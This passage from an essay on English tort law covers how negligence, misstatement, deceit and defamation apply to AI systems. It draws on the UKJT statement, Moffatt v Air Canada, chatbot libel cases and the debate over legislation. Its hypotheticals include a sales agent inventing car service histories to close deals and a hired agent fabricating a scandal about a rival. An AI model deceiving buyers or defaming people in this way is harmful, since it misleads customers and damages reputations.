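Even if the answer counts as the supplier's, the bakery owner has to prove carelessness. Slaughter and May report that the UKJT would look for carelessness in the decisions that allowed the output, such as those about design, testing and deployment. Suppose the supplier had tested Ellie on 1,000 questions about fees and it got 998 right. A judge might well find that the supplier took reasonable care, and the bakery owner would lose. Because nobody is vicariously liable for an AI, a customer may have weaker rights after getting a wrong answer from the chatbot than after getting the same answer from a careless employee on the phone.

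#### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known chatbot case is Canadian. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot told him that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket, even if he had already travelled. The answer linked to a page with the real rule, that passengers couldn't claim after travelling. He paid full price and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused his claim.

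In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online, ruled in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. AI Standard of Care's *Customer service* records that the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt had no reason to think that one page of the site was more reliable than another. He received C$650.88 for the extra fare, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees.

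An English judge would probably reach the same result but would need more steps. Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, points out that the tribunal found a duty without citing any authority for it. An English judge would have to apply *Hedley Byrne* and explain how an airline becomes responsible for words that nobody wrote. If staff wrote the chatbot's replies in advance, it is enough to say that the chatbot is part of the airline's website. The tribunal had no evidence about how the chatbot worked, but Moffatt used it before ChatGPT came out, so it may well have followed a script. If so, it wasn't AI under the UKJT's definition, and the decision is less relevant to autonomous systems than its fame suggests.

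An English customer might not need to prove negligence, because he bought his ticket after reading the chatbot's answer. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service becomes part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. A business customer could use the Misrepresentation Act 1967, under which the other party pays damages unless it proves that it reasonably believed what it said. The airline would struggle to prove this, since nobody there believed that passengers could claim after travelling. Both statutes still require the statement to be the airline's, but the customer doesn't have to prove that the airline was careless.

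Claims like Moffatt's are also small. Wong doubts that an individual misled by ChatGPT would find it worthwhile to sue OpenAI, which may be one reason England has no decision on the point.

#### Reasonable reliance

A claimant must have reasonably relied on the statement. In *Steel v NRAM* (2018), a borrower's solicitor wrongly told a lender that her client was paying off its whole loan. The lender gave up all its security without looking at its own file. The Supreme Court held that the solicitor owed the lender no duty of care, because the lender could easily have checked and she had no reason to expect that it wouldn't.

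According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the relevant factors for a chatbot in the draft were how the company marketed it, whether it was for consumers or professionals, whether users knew it was AI, and what society expected of language models at the time. An accountant who takes the VAT threshold from a free chatbot, when a single search would find the official page, is in much the same position as the lender. A pensioner who asks her own bank's chatbot whether moving her savings will cost her interest is in a different position, because the bank is the obvious place to check.

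The user's prompts also matter, partly because they are evidence of what the user understood. A user who spends half an hour persuading a bank's chatbot to call itself his financial adviser can't reasonably claim that he relied on that title.

Wong thinks the hardest question will be the scope of the duty, meaning which losses it covers. He starts from *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), in which the Supreme Court looked at the purpose of an auditor's advice. For a chatbot, the purpose would depend heavily on what the provider said the chatbot could do. If the provider markets it as an "intelligent assistant", Wong sees an argument that the duty covers what a human secretary would be expected to get right. A secretary would be expected to copy a deadline correctly from a letter, but not to know whether a £90,000 settlement is taxable. On that argument, the provider would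 be more exposed to liability for a wrong deadline than for a wrong answer about tax, even if the chatbot gave both with equal confidence.

#### What a disclaimer can do

Heller's disclaimer protected it from liability in 1963, but the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 later made such notices, as well as contracts, subject to a reasonableness test. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and disclaimed responsibility to the buyer. She relied on the valuation, and the chimneys later fell through the roof. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer was unreasonable because the surveyor knew that buyers of cheaper houses rarely pay for a second survey. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now applies a fairness test to notices aimed at consumers.

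An "AI can make mistakes" disclaimer under each of Ellie's answers would probably not protect the supplier if the only alternative was a fifty-minute phone queue. The same disclaimer gives more protection to the supplier of a free general chatbot, whose users can look elsewhere and haven't paid for the answer. Wong similarly argues that it would be odd if a general disclaimer removed all duty from a person who gives detailed legal or medical advice for a fee.

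Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise organisations to tell users that a chatbot is AI-powered, that it may be wrong, and that its views aren't the organisation's. The first two warnings are sensible, but the third makes little sense for Ellie, which is there to explain the supplier's own terms. As with the route-planning app, a specific warning would be more useful, such as "Ellie can't see your contract, so check any exit fee on page 2 of your bill".

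### Deceit

Deceit requires dishonesty. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. They honestly thought that official consent was a formality, but the Board of Trade refused it for most of the line. The House of Lords held that the directors weren't liable, because a person who makes a false statement commits deceit only if they know it is false, don't believe it, or are reckless in not caring whether it is true. The defendant must also intend the claimant to act on the statement, and the claimant must do so.

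A chatbot has no beliefs that a court could examine, so deceit requires dishonesty by a human. The UKJT considers that a person can be liable for deceit even if nobody read the output before it was sent. Slaughter and May report that this is possible if the person knew enough about the parameters of the representation and intended others to act on it, or if they were reckless about its truth. A&O Shearman explain that human involvement in the system's parameters, objectives or deployment can be enough, without anyone reviewing each message.

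Suppose a used-car dealer has an AI agent that answers buyers' questions. The dealer never reads the conversations, and a buyer pays £14,000 for a car after the agent gives a false answer.

| What the dealer did | Liable in deceit? |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to describe every car as having had one owner, knowing that many had had more | Yes, because the dealer chose the lie |
| Deleted crash reports from the records so that the agent would describe damaged cars as sound | Yes, because the dealer planned the false answers without writing them |
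| Told the agent to say whatever would close the sale, and ignored complaints that it invented service histories | Probably, because the dealer didn't care whether the answers were true |
| Gave the agent accurate records and told it not to guess, but it invented a service history | No, though the buyer may have another claim |

In the third row, the complaints matter as much as the instruction. Even serious carelessness isn't recklessness, and a dealer who honestly thought the agent would stick to the records wasn't reckless. But after the fifth complaint, it is much harder to believe that he still thought so.

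Deceit may also be hard to prove against a large company, where knowledge is divided among many people. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew that its foundations kept failing, but his agent didn't and told the buyer that it was sound. The Court of Appeal held that this wasn't deceit, because neither man had been dishonest and the court couldn't add the owner's knowledge to the agent's words. If an engineer knows that the AI sales agent invents service histories, and a manager who doesn't know sets its targets, the buyer may likewise struggle to find one dishonest person. Unlike the trading program in *Quoine v B2C2*, a language model has no single programmer whose knowledge would settle the matter. The buyer has a much stronger case if somebody deliberately kept the manager from finding out.

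If a buyer proves deceit, the dealer can't rely on a disclaimer of liability for its own fraud or reduce the damages by arguing that she should have checked. She can also recover losses caused directly by the lie, even if nobody could have foreseen them.

### Defamation

A statement is defamatory if it lowers someone in the eyes of other people. The claimant must show that the statement refers to them and that the defendant published it, which means communicating it to at least one other person. Since the Defamation Act 2013, they must also show that it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. For a business, serious harm means serious financial loss.

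A publisher can be liable for defamation without having been careless. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper printed a comic sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones who was in Dieppe with a woman who wasn't his wife. The paper said the character was invented. A real barrister called Artemus Jones sued, and the House of Lords upheld his award of £1,750. An AI system that makes up a crime and attaches a real person's name to it does something very similar. Because liability doesn't depend on carelessness, most of the argument over AI and defamation is about who published the words.

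#### From the draft to the final statement

The draft divided publishers into primary and secondary. Mishcon de Reya explain that primary publishers create the defamatory material, while secondary publishers, such as newsagents, pass on other people's. Secondary publishers have more protection under statute. The UKJT wondered whether the creator of an autonomous AI is a primary publisher of what it generates or more likely a secondary one.

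Neither label fits the developer of a language model well, because the developer didn't choose the words and isn't passing on anybody else's. In July the UKJT dropped the distinction and asked whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. It called this question "highly fact-specific", but thought the answer was more likely to be yes if someone manually reviewed the output first, or deliberately used the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. This test is an improvement because a judge can apply it without first deciding who created the words.

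Automated journalism is the easiest case. Suppose a local news site uses AI to turn court records into 300 short reports a week, and one wrongly says that a witness in a fraud trial was convicted of the fraud. Even though nobody at the site read the report, the site authorised its publication, because the system's purpose was to put those reports in front of readers. Whittaker reports that businesses which publish AI content will most likely be liable as commercial publishers.

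If a charity's press officer asks a chatbot to write a statement about a former treasurer, reads it and sends it to journalists, the charity has published it, even though software wrote the words. It shouldn't help the charity if the press officer checked only the spelling, because she still decided to send it.

The UKJT's emphasis on review could give some companies a reason not to read what their systems produce. If a software supplier samples one in every hundred of its customers' outputs for quality, a claimant could point to the sampling as participation, although the argument would be weak if nobody had sampled the words in question. The news site doesn't benefit from skipping review, because it is a publisher either way and a reviewer might have caught the mistake.

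The third case is a foundation model developer that has only licensed its model. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that even this developer may be a publisher if it has enough practical ability to prevent further publication. An English precedent is *Byrne v Deane* (1937), where somebody pinned an allegedly defamatory verse to the wall of a golf club. The Court of Appeal held that the club's owners had published the verse by leaving it up, but the claim failed because the verse wasn't defamatory.

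The golf club could take down the notice because it owned the wall, but a developer's control over a chatbot's statements depends on where the model runs. If the news site runs a downloaded copy on its own computers, the developer can't remove the article accusing the witness of fraud or stop the model from producing another. If the site sends its requests to the developer's servers, and the model keeps repeating the accusation after the witness complains, the developer could block further repetitions, though it still couldn't take the existing article off the site. The argument for holding the developer liable is therefore strongest for false outputs repeated after a complaint, and weak for the first one.

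A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public falls between these cases. It could argue that it isn't publishing "to the public" because its chatbot composes each answer for one user. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, since a letter to one person can be defamatory, and nobody other than the company took part in composing the answer.

#### Defences written for human authors

Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 protects someone who was not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement, took reasonable care over its publication, and had no reason to believe that they were contributing to a defamatory statement. The Act defines the author as the statement's originator, who is hard to identify when a chatbot invents an accusation. The developer can argue that it did not originate the statement, while the claimant will reply that the words came from the developer's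 model. A company that only provides a system for retrieving or copying statements isn't an author, but a language model that invents a conviction is generating a statement rather than retrieving it.

The requirement about belief is also hard to apply, because every developer knows that its model will eventually defame somebody. If that general knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, no AI company could ever use it, so a judge might require knowledge of the particular accusation, which a complaint would provide.

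Section 5 of the 2013 Act gives a website operator a defence if it didn't post the statement. The defence fails if the claimant can't identify the poster and complains to the operator, and the operator then doesn't follow a set procedure, which normally starts with contacting the poster. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that the UKJT finds it unclear how either section applies to AI, and they ask who the "poster" of an AI-generated statement would be.

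Suppose a travel site uses AI to write hotel summaries, and one falsely says that the owner has a conviction for food poisoning. The owner would argue that the site itself posted the statement, which would defeat the website operator's defence. If a judge disagreed, the site would have no poster to forward the complaint to. The regulations require an operator that can't contact the poster to remove the statement within 48 hours, so the defence would simply require removal on request. That would be a workable compromise, but Parliament designed the defence for forums with human users, and a site that generates its own content has a weak claim to it.

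Whittaker reports that several ordinary defences won't be available for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed. The defence of honest opinion fails if the defendant didn't hold the opinion, and the public interest defence depends on a reasonable belief that publishing the statement was in the public interest. If nobody at the news site read the report, nobody there held the required opinion or belief. Truth remains available because it doesn't depend on who or what wrote the statement. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) similarly concludes that AI operators lack the protection given to mere hosts of users' content.

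### Rulings from abroad

No UK court had given judgment in a libel claim about AI content by November 2025, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). Foreign courts have ruled on such claims, though under different laws.

In *Walters v OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about gun rights. After several failed attempts, it produced a summary that falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The court gave three independent reasons, according to Tedone's *AI one year on* (2026). First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, partly because Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew ChatGPT's limits. Second, Walters hadn't proved fault. Third, he couldn't show any recoverable damages.

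Walters would probably lose in England too, mainly because he couldn't show serious harm. Only one person saw the accusation, and that person didn't believe it. His failure to prove fault wouldn't matter, because English law doesn't require claimants to prove it.

The warnings are the most doubtful part, because a standing notice that AI can make mistakes gives a reader no particular reason to disbelieve an accusation of embezzlement. English judges read a statement in context. In *Charleston v News Group* (1995), a newspaper printed pictures of two soap actors' faces on the bodies of people in pornographic poses. The House of Lords rejected the actors' claim because the article made clear that the pictures were fakes. That explanation was about those specific pictures, whereas a chatbot's standing notice is general. Tedone expects such notices to carry less weight as people come to trust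 AI more.

*Charleston* may also matter for fake images. In January 2026 a claimant began a class action against xAI over sexualised pictures that its chatbot Grok allegedly made from her photographs. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, she argues that the pictures are defamatory because they look like real photographs. The pictures did not come with an article telling viewers that they were fake.

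Proving serious harm will often be the main obstacle in England, because different users get different answers. A builder who discovers a false accusation by asking a chatbot about himself hasn't shown that anyone else saw it. Suppose the provider's logs record 4,000 other people asking about him last year, and an expert who reruns their questions finds that 3% of the answers call him a fraudster. About 120 people probably read the accusation. That might be enough if many were potential customers, but he would need to get the logs from the provider.

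A German court gave much less weight to warnings. On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop showing false claims about two connected publishing companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. In January, searches that combined a company name with the German word for a scam had produced an overview that accused the publishers of trapping customers in subscriptions and mixed in information about unrelated businesses. The publishers complained on 2 February, and a similar overview was still appearing eight days later.

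Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and was liable only once someone had told it of an obvious violation. The court treated the overview as Google's own content. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that one reason was that the overview had its own wording and structure, and opened by answering "Yes" to the suggestion of dishonesty. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court also rejected the defences that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly.

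Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, writes that the falsehood is ordinary but the theory of liability is not. That theory would be a change for English law too. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), Google's search results showed a forum snippet that called a company's training courses a scam. Mr Justice Eady held that Google had not published the snippet, because no one at Google had chosen the words and Google had only helped users find them. An English judge could accept that decision and still follow the Munich decision, since a snippet copies someone's sentence while an overview generates a new one. That distinction also fits the UKJT's test of participation.

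The Munich decision is a limited guide because it was an interim order and the publishers didn't have to prove serious financial loss. A German court can also order someone to stop making false claims without finding fault. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

Two American claims against Google are at an earlier stage. In one, a Delaware judge refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss a claim by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. He alleges that Google's Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge left the novel issues for later, including Starbuck's theory that Google deliberately built bias against him into the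 model. He says he learned this from the chatbot, and the judge wouldn't rule out that an AI tool can review its own programming. A chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence, because the process that produces false statements about people can also produce false statements about training. Starbuck probably needs the theory because American public figures must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. English defamation law doesn't require this proof, so he could leave the theory out of a claim there.

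The other claim, by the Minnesota company LTL LED, would be better suited to English law. LTL LED alleges that a Google tool made up a damaging statement about it that the cited sources didn't support. Quinn Emanuel report that customers cancelled contracts and that the company is seeking over $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota state courts in January 2026. If an English company could show that customers cancelled because they had read the false statement, it would have the evidence of serious financial loss that Walters lacked.

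## Relying on existing law or legislating

English judges haven't yet had to decide a claim like LTL LED's, but the UKJT is confident that they could do so under existing law.

The UKJT's confidence that English law can decide claims about AI depends on three premises. The first is that there is always a person or company to hold responsible. Freshfields explain that because an AI has no legal personality, responsibility has to fall on those who develop, deploy and use it. Lavy told the Law Gazette that in most real examples the harm comes from the use of AI, or sometimes from a decision not to use it. The second is that negligence grows by analogy. Wiggin's *Liability for AI Harms* quotes the UKJT as crediting negligence with "a track record of flexibility" and an ability to adapt gradually to new facts. The third, reported by A&O Shearman, is that AI creates no greater difficulties than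 earlier technologies did.

A claimant needs someone who was careless, as well as someone who chose to build or deploy the system. Similarly, most people who fall down a staircase have no claim, even though somebody chose to build it. At the launch, Lavy accepted that consultees had asked about harm from a reasonable deployment, and that strict liability doesn't cover pure software. In that case, according to the statement as quoted by Freshfields, "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

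The choice may also be remote from the harm. Suppose a marketing agency's AI agent hires a second agent through an online market, and the second agent invents a safety scandal about a rival. The agency chose the first agent but had never heard of the second. A judge could still ask whether the agency should have limited what its agent could hire. The rival therefore has somebody to sue, but the claim is harder than Lavy's remark suggests.

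The premise about analogy has the most history behind it, in cases ranging from ginger beer to bitcoin. The premise about proof is the weakest, because an injured person may need an experiment that only the developer can run. But even if all three premises are sound, they show only that a judge can decide the claim, possibly by dismissing it.

### Does the statement oppose reform?

Commentators disagree about whether the UKJT says only that courts can decide AI claims or also that Parliament needn't change the law. Legal IT Insider reports that the UKJT found existing law sufficient for most disputes, "rather than requiring additional legislation". Mills & Reeve read the final statement similarly. Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech* says that English law needs no new liability regime "at least for now".

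Whittaker, who advised the drafters, is more careful, writing that the statement isn't a proposal for reform and that the limits of product liability leave a gap that Parliament may have to fill. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* likewise describes the draft as clarifying how existing law applies.

The passages that lawyers quote from the statement support the narrower reading. The UKJT says there is "no conceptual reason" why negligence can't apply to AI failures, and no practical difficulty "in many cases", which allows for difficulty in others. It also concedes that judges may have to develop the law of tort for highly autonomous systems. The UKJT does not advise Parliament to leave the law alone in any of the passages that Wiggin, Mishcon de Reya and Freshfields quote.

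Lavy is partly responsible for the confusion. Legal IT Insider quotes him as saying that remedies for AI harms do "not require a new liability regime", but he also said that the drafters had avoided giving any opinion on what the law should be. The two remarks are compatible, because saying that a new regime isn't required is different from arguing against one.

### The case for leaving the law alone

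Those who want Parliament to wait can point out that statutes go out of date. The European Commission's proposed AI Act of April 2021 barely covered general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and the EU's lawmakers had to add rules for such models before passing the Act. An English Act passed in 2021 might have had the same gap, whereas the law of negligence did not need amending.

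Parliament legislated early for self-driving vehicles, creating strict liability in 2018. More than seven years later, the list of vehicles it applied to was still empty. An unused Act does little damage, but a badly drafted one in force could do more. If Parliament made everyone who "deploys" AI strictly liable, for instance, a village surgery might have to insure itself against mistakes in its transcription software that only the supplier could prevent. Whittaker sees the UKJT's confidence in the common law, "without the need for hasty or prescriptive legislation", as perhaps the most important thing about its statement.

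Flexibility also makes the law less predictable for businesses, because a new rule developed by judges normally applies to past events. If the Supreme Court decides in 2030 that foundation model developers owe patients a duty of care, the duty will cover a model released in 2026, when lawyers were advising that there probably was no such duty. A statute usually applies only to later events, and Parliament can give companies a year or two to prepare. A company that cares mainly about predictability might therefore prefer an Act.

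The UKJT's best precedent for flexibility also ended with an Act. Bryan J treated bitcoin as property in 2019, and Parliament confirmed the general point in the Property (Digital Assets etc.) Act 2025, removing the remaining doubt in two clauses. That is a good argument for letting courts start, but it hardly shows that legislation is unnecessary.

#### English law as a choice for business

Vos's main argument for early clarity is commercial. In a lecture in Sydney on 18 August 2026, he said that businesses will choose legal systems that make liability for AI clear. He thought the EU's new Product Liability Directive would lead to difficulty "and even confusion" over chatbots and social media. US courts, he said, disagree about whether the constitutional protection of free speech shields AI companies from claims. Businesses' choice of legal system matters to the UK because legal services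 contribute £37bn a year to its economy, according to his 2025 speech.

This argument makes sense for contracts. A Korean robot maker and a Brazilian hospital group can agree that English law governs their deal, and they will want to know how it applies to AI. The argument is much less relevant to negligence, because injured people don't choose which law applies. If a robot injures a patient in Leeds, an English court will usually apply English law because the injury happened there. So Parliament could make it easier for the patient to sue without making English law much less attractive for the contract between the two companies. The companies might even welcome the new rule if it were clear.

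### The case for legislating

The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has supported the UKJT's work, but its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, told the Law Gazette that the law should make it easier to prove what caused harm from AI and who has to pay. A statement of existing law can't make that change. CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) repeated his remark on 25 March, more than three months before the final statement. In July the Law Society's vice president, Brett Dixon, welcomed the finished text for the clarity it gave members.

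A claimant can learn from a clear statement what she has to prove, but proving it will be just as expensive. The July passage on material contribution helps only in unusual cases with several causes. Jeffery wants something closer to what the Law Commission has since proposed for defective products, which is a presumption that the defendant has to rebut.

#### When nobody has been careless

Some academics doubt that analogies with older tools work as well as the UKJT thinks. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), the American law professor Andrew Selbst argues that AI puts something inscrutable between a person's decision and its consequences. Users can't predict its errors and may not be able to concentrate well enough to catch them, and the errors may harm some groups more than others.

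The last problem is that a lower average error rate can hide a higher one for some patients. Suppose a hospital's radiologists miss 6% of tumours, whoever the patient is. The hospital buys a tool that misses only 4% overall, but 12% among the tenth of patients whose lungs are scarred and about 3% among everyone else. The hospital now misses fewer tumours overall, but patients with scarred lungs are twice as likely as before to have a tumour missed.

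If the hospital knew this, it was probably careless not to send those scans to a radiologist. If nobody had measured it, the patient must prove that the hospital or the developer should have. She may succeed, since testing a tool on different kinds of patient is an obvious precaution. But there will always be some group that nobody could reasonably have thought to test, and its members can't recover damages for negligence. This is consistent with the UKJT's view that loss without fault normally goes uncompensated, but it is a reason to consider changing the rule.

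#### The human rights committee

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on AI on 14 September 2026 after receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten evidence sessions. It called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and concluded that gaps between regulators would leave some people without redress. It also objected that developers pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, which often have less money and are worse placed to spot the risks.

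The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers. Academics had asked the committee for something similar. Their submission, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI Written Evidence*, called for a "robust liability framework" for harm involving several actors.

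The committee's findings conflict with the UKJT's less than they seem to. Several of its examples, such as the profiling of prisoners, concern public authorities, which the UKJT left out. Others involve harm that negligence law doesn't compensate. If a supermarket's face-recognition system wrongly identifies a woman as a shoplifter and staff march her out in front of her neighbours, she has no claim in negligence for the humiliation alone, without injury or financial loss. She might have a claim in defamation, or under data protection or equality law, but each has its own conditions and she might not meet any of them. A lawyer can describe each of these rules accurately and still agree with the committee that they are patchy.

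The UKJT and the committee disagree mainly about contracts. The UKJT treats it as normal for businesses to divide the risk between themselves, but the committee thinks responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. In the toy retailer example, the model supplier caused a £5m loss and paid only £100,000 of it. If Parliament gave developers a duty that they couldn't exclude by contract, the supplier might have to pay much more, and would have more reason to test its model. It would probably also charge more, so its customers would bear some of the cost.

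#### The business committee

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists "inadequate liability and redress mechanisms" as one of ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The committee thinks five approaches may be needed together, including a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm and a framework of digital rights with its own remedies.

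A new statutory duty wouldn't necessarily help anyone sue. When a company breaks a statutory duty, a victim can claim damages for the breach only if Parliament intended that. Since 2013, an injured worker generally can't sue just because the employer broke health and safety regulations, and has to prove negligence instead. If ministers copied that model, the regulator could fine an AI developer, but the people the developer had hurt would have much the same claims as now.

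They might have better evidence, though. The committee also complains that developers don't have to report incidents. If the pharmacy chatbot's developer had been required to report every dangerous dose it learned of, the injured girl's lawyers could show what it knew and when. That could help her more than a new right to sue. Enforcement would still be a problem, because most companies building the most advanced models are American or Chinese and, as the committee points out, outside the UK's reach.

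#### The Government's answer

The Government had two months to reply to the human rights committee. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed "with no commitments", and that the group has joined others in writing to the Prime Minister and the Minister for AI. A reply to the business committee would normally be due in January 2027. For now the Government has promised only to consult on liability for cyber breaches, while the Law Commission is reviewing product liability.

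#### Costs that aren't in the price

Jonathan Goldsmith, a Law Society Council member writing for himself, has a different complaint. He calls the statement "marvellous" as a guide but says it discusses AI as if using it had no wider costs. He lists the loss of skills among young lawyers, the electricity and water that data centres use, the effect on people's health, and dependence on American and Chinese technology. He was responding to the UKJT's example of a professional who could be negligent for not using a very effective system available "at reasonable cost". He thinks that cost should include more than the price.

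Most of this lies outside a statement on private law. A judge deciding a negligence claim can't do much about how much electricity data centres use. But his point about skills matters for the UKJT's own advice, because the UKJT expects experienced people to oversee what AI produces. People gain that experience by doing the work that AI is now taking over. If a firm stops training juniors to read leases, in fifteen years it may have nobody who can spot the software's mistakes.

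Goldsmith also asks whether a solicitor could lawfully refuse to use AI because she believes it damages the public interest. The solicitor probably could if she told the client before being hired that she wouldn't use it, and explained what that would cost. A client who agrees to pay £2.4m for a search that software could do for £200,000 can't easily complain later. If she doesn't tell the client, her principles are unlikely to be a defence.

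### When a claim costs more than it is worth

SCL reports the UKJT's view that the lack of AI-specific legislation "does not leave victims without remedies". That depends on what counts as a remedy. A court may be able to find for a claimant, but that doesn't help her if she can't afford to bring the case, which was APIL's main concern.

The bakery owner lost £6,000 because her energy supplier's chatbot gave her a wrong answer. In England most claims worth up to £10,000 go through a simplified small claims procedure, in which the loser normally doesn't pay the winner's lawyers. The winner can usually recover no more than £750 for an expert. If she needed a £15,000 report to show that the supplier had tested its chatbot carelessly, she could win and still be more than £8,000 worse off than if she hadn't sued.

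She has another option, because small businesses can complain about energy suppliers to an ombudsman for free. The ombudsman can order the supplier to put things right without a trial about how the AI works. Bank customers have a similar service. But someone who loses £6,000 by relying on a general chatbot for tax advice has no ombudsman. Whether a person has a practical remedy may depend less on the law of negligence than on which industry's chatbot misled them.

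Spreading the cost of suing across many claimants is hard. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), one man tried to claim damages on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked. The Supreme Court stopped the claim because each user's loss needed individual proof. A claim on behalf of 50,000 people who each lost £40 through one faulty shopping agent could fail for the same reason.

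This affects safety as well as compensation. Suppose a careless developer's product injures 1,000 people and causes each of them £50,000 of harm, or £50m in total. If only 30 sue and 20 of them win, the developer pays £1m in damages, which is 2% of the harm. A £5m safeguard would have prevented all of it, but a developer that thought only about damages wouldn't pay for it.

Supporters of the existing law can fairly say that the same is true of medical claims, and that an AI Act wouldn't make experts any cheaper. But the problem remains, even though it is older than AI. The UKJT's argument holds for a retailer with £5m at stake. People with small losses, or with large ones that are expensive to explain, also have rights under English law, but some of them have no practical way of using those rights.

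### No English ruling yet

In mid-August 2026, Mishcon de Reya wrote that it was not yet clear how the English courts would deal with AI claims. By early December, it seems that no English court had cited the final statement in a judgment or decided whether someone was negligent in building or using an AI system.

Five months is too short a time to read much into this. The bitcoin case came within weeks of the UKJT's first statement because the insurer wanted an urgent injunction. Disputed injury claims usually take more than a year to reach trial once started, and most settle before then.

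Relying on judges to adapt the law is also difficult because a settled case creates no precedent. In a 1974 article, the American scholar Marc Galanter pointed out that organisations that are often in court can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones they expect to win. A developer facing fifty claims could settle with the five most sympathetic claimants and fight a hopeless claim in the Court of Appeal. The first AI precedents might then favour developers more than they would have if judges had decided all fifty claims.

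### Should judges state the law first?

Companies releasing AI products now need legal advice, and a statement like the UKJT's avoids the wait for a suitable case. Vos argued in a lecture in Sydney that lawyers and judges should be working out who is liable for AI. He also said that app developers "may well be liable" if they market chatbot friends to teenagers without enough care over subjects such as self-harm. But as Master of the Rolls, he heads the civil side of the Court of Appeal, which might hear the first important appeal on AI liability. A company defending a claim over such a chatbot might question whether the court had an open mind.

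English law doesn't treat this as a serious problem. In *Locabail v Bayfield* (2000), the Court of Appeal said that a judge's lectures and articles won't ordinarily be a reason to stand down. It did order a retrial in one of the cases before it, because the part-time judge in an injury claim had written articles strongly hostile to insurers. Nothing in the UKJT's measured language is comparable, and another judge could always hear the case.

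A better objection is that judges usually make law after hearing two sides with something at stake. In 1843, after Daniel M'Naghten was acquitted of murder, the House of Lords asked the judges general questions about insanity. Mr Justice Maule was reluctant to answer because there was no real case before him and he had heard no argument, but the judges' answers are still the basis of the insanity defence in England.

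The UKJT changed its text in response to consultation, but it gave people only about a month to comment. A court may not hear the missing counterarguments either. If an AI claim came up at a one-sided hearing, as the bitcoin case did, one of the statement's predictions could become precedent without anyone having seriously opposed it.

The UKJT's task of promoting English law makes this more awkward. The Law Commission also has a judge in the chair, but Parliament set it up to review the law and recommend changes, and it doesn't need to show that the present law works well. The UKJT may also be testing its chair's own ideas. According to Legal Futures' *It will soon be negligent not to use AI*, Vos publicly predicted that professionals would become liable for failing to use AI. The group he chaired later said that they could be. The barristers who drafted the text may well have reached that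 view independently, but an outsider can't tell.

On balance the statement seems worth having, since without it businesses would rely on advice from their own lawyers that nobody else could check or criticise. Most of the benefit would remain if a retired judge or an academic chaired the group. The courts could also reduce the risk by asking for full argument from both sides before adopting any of the statement's conclusions, particularly those that would determine whether an injured person receives any compensation.
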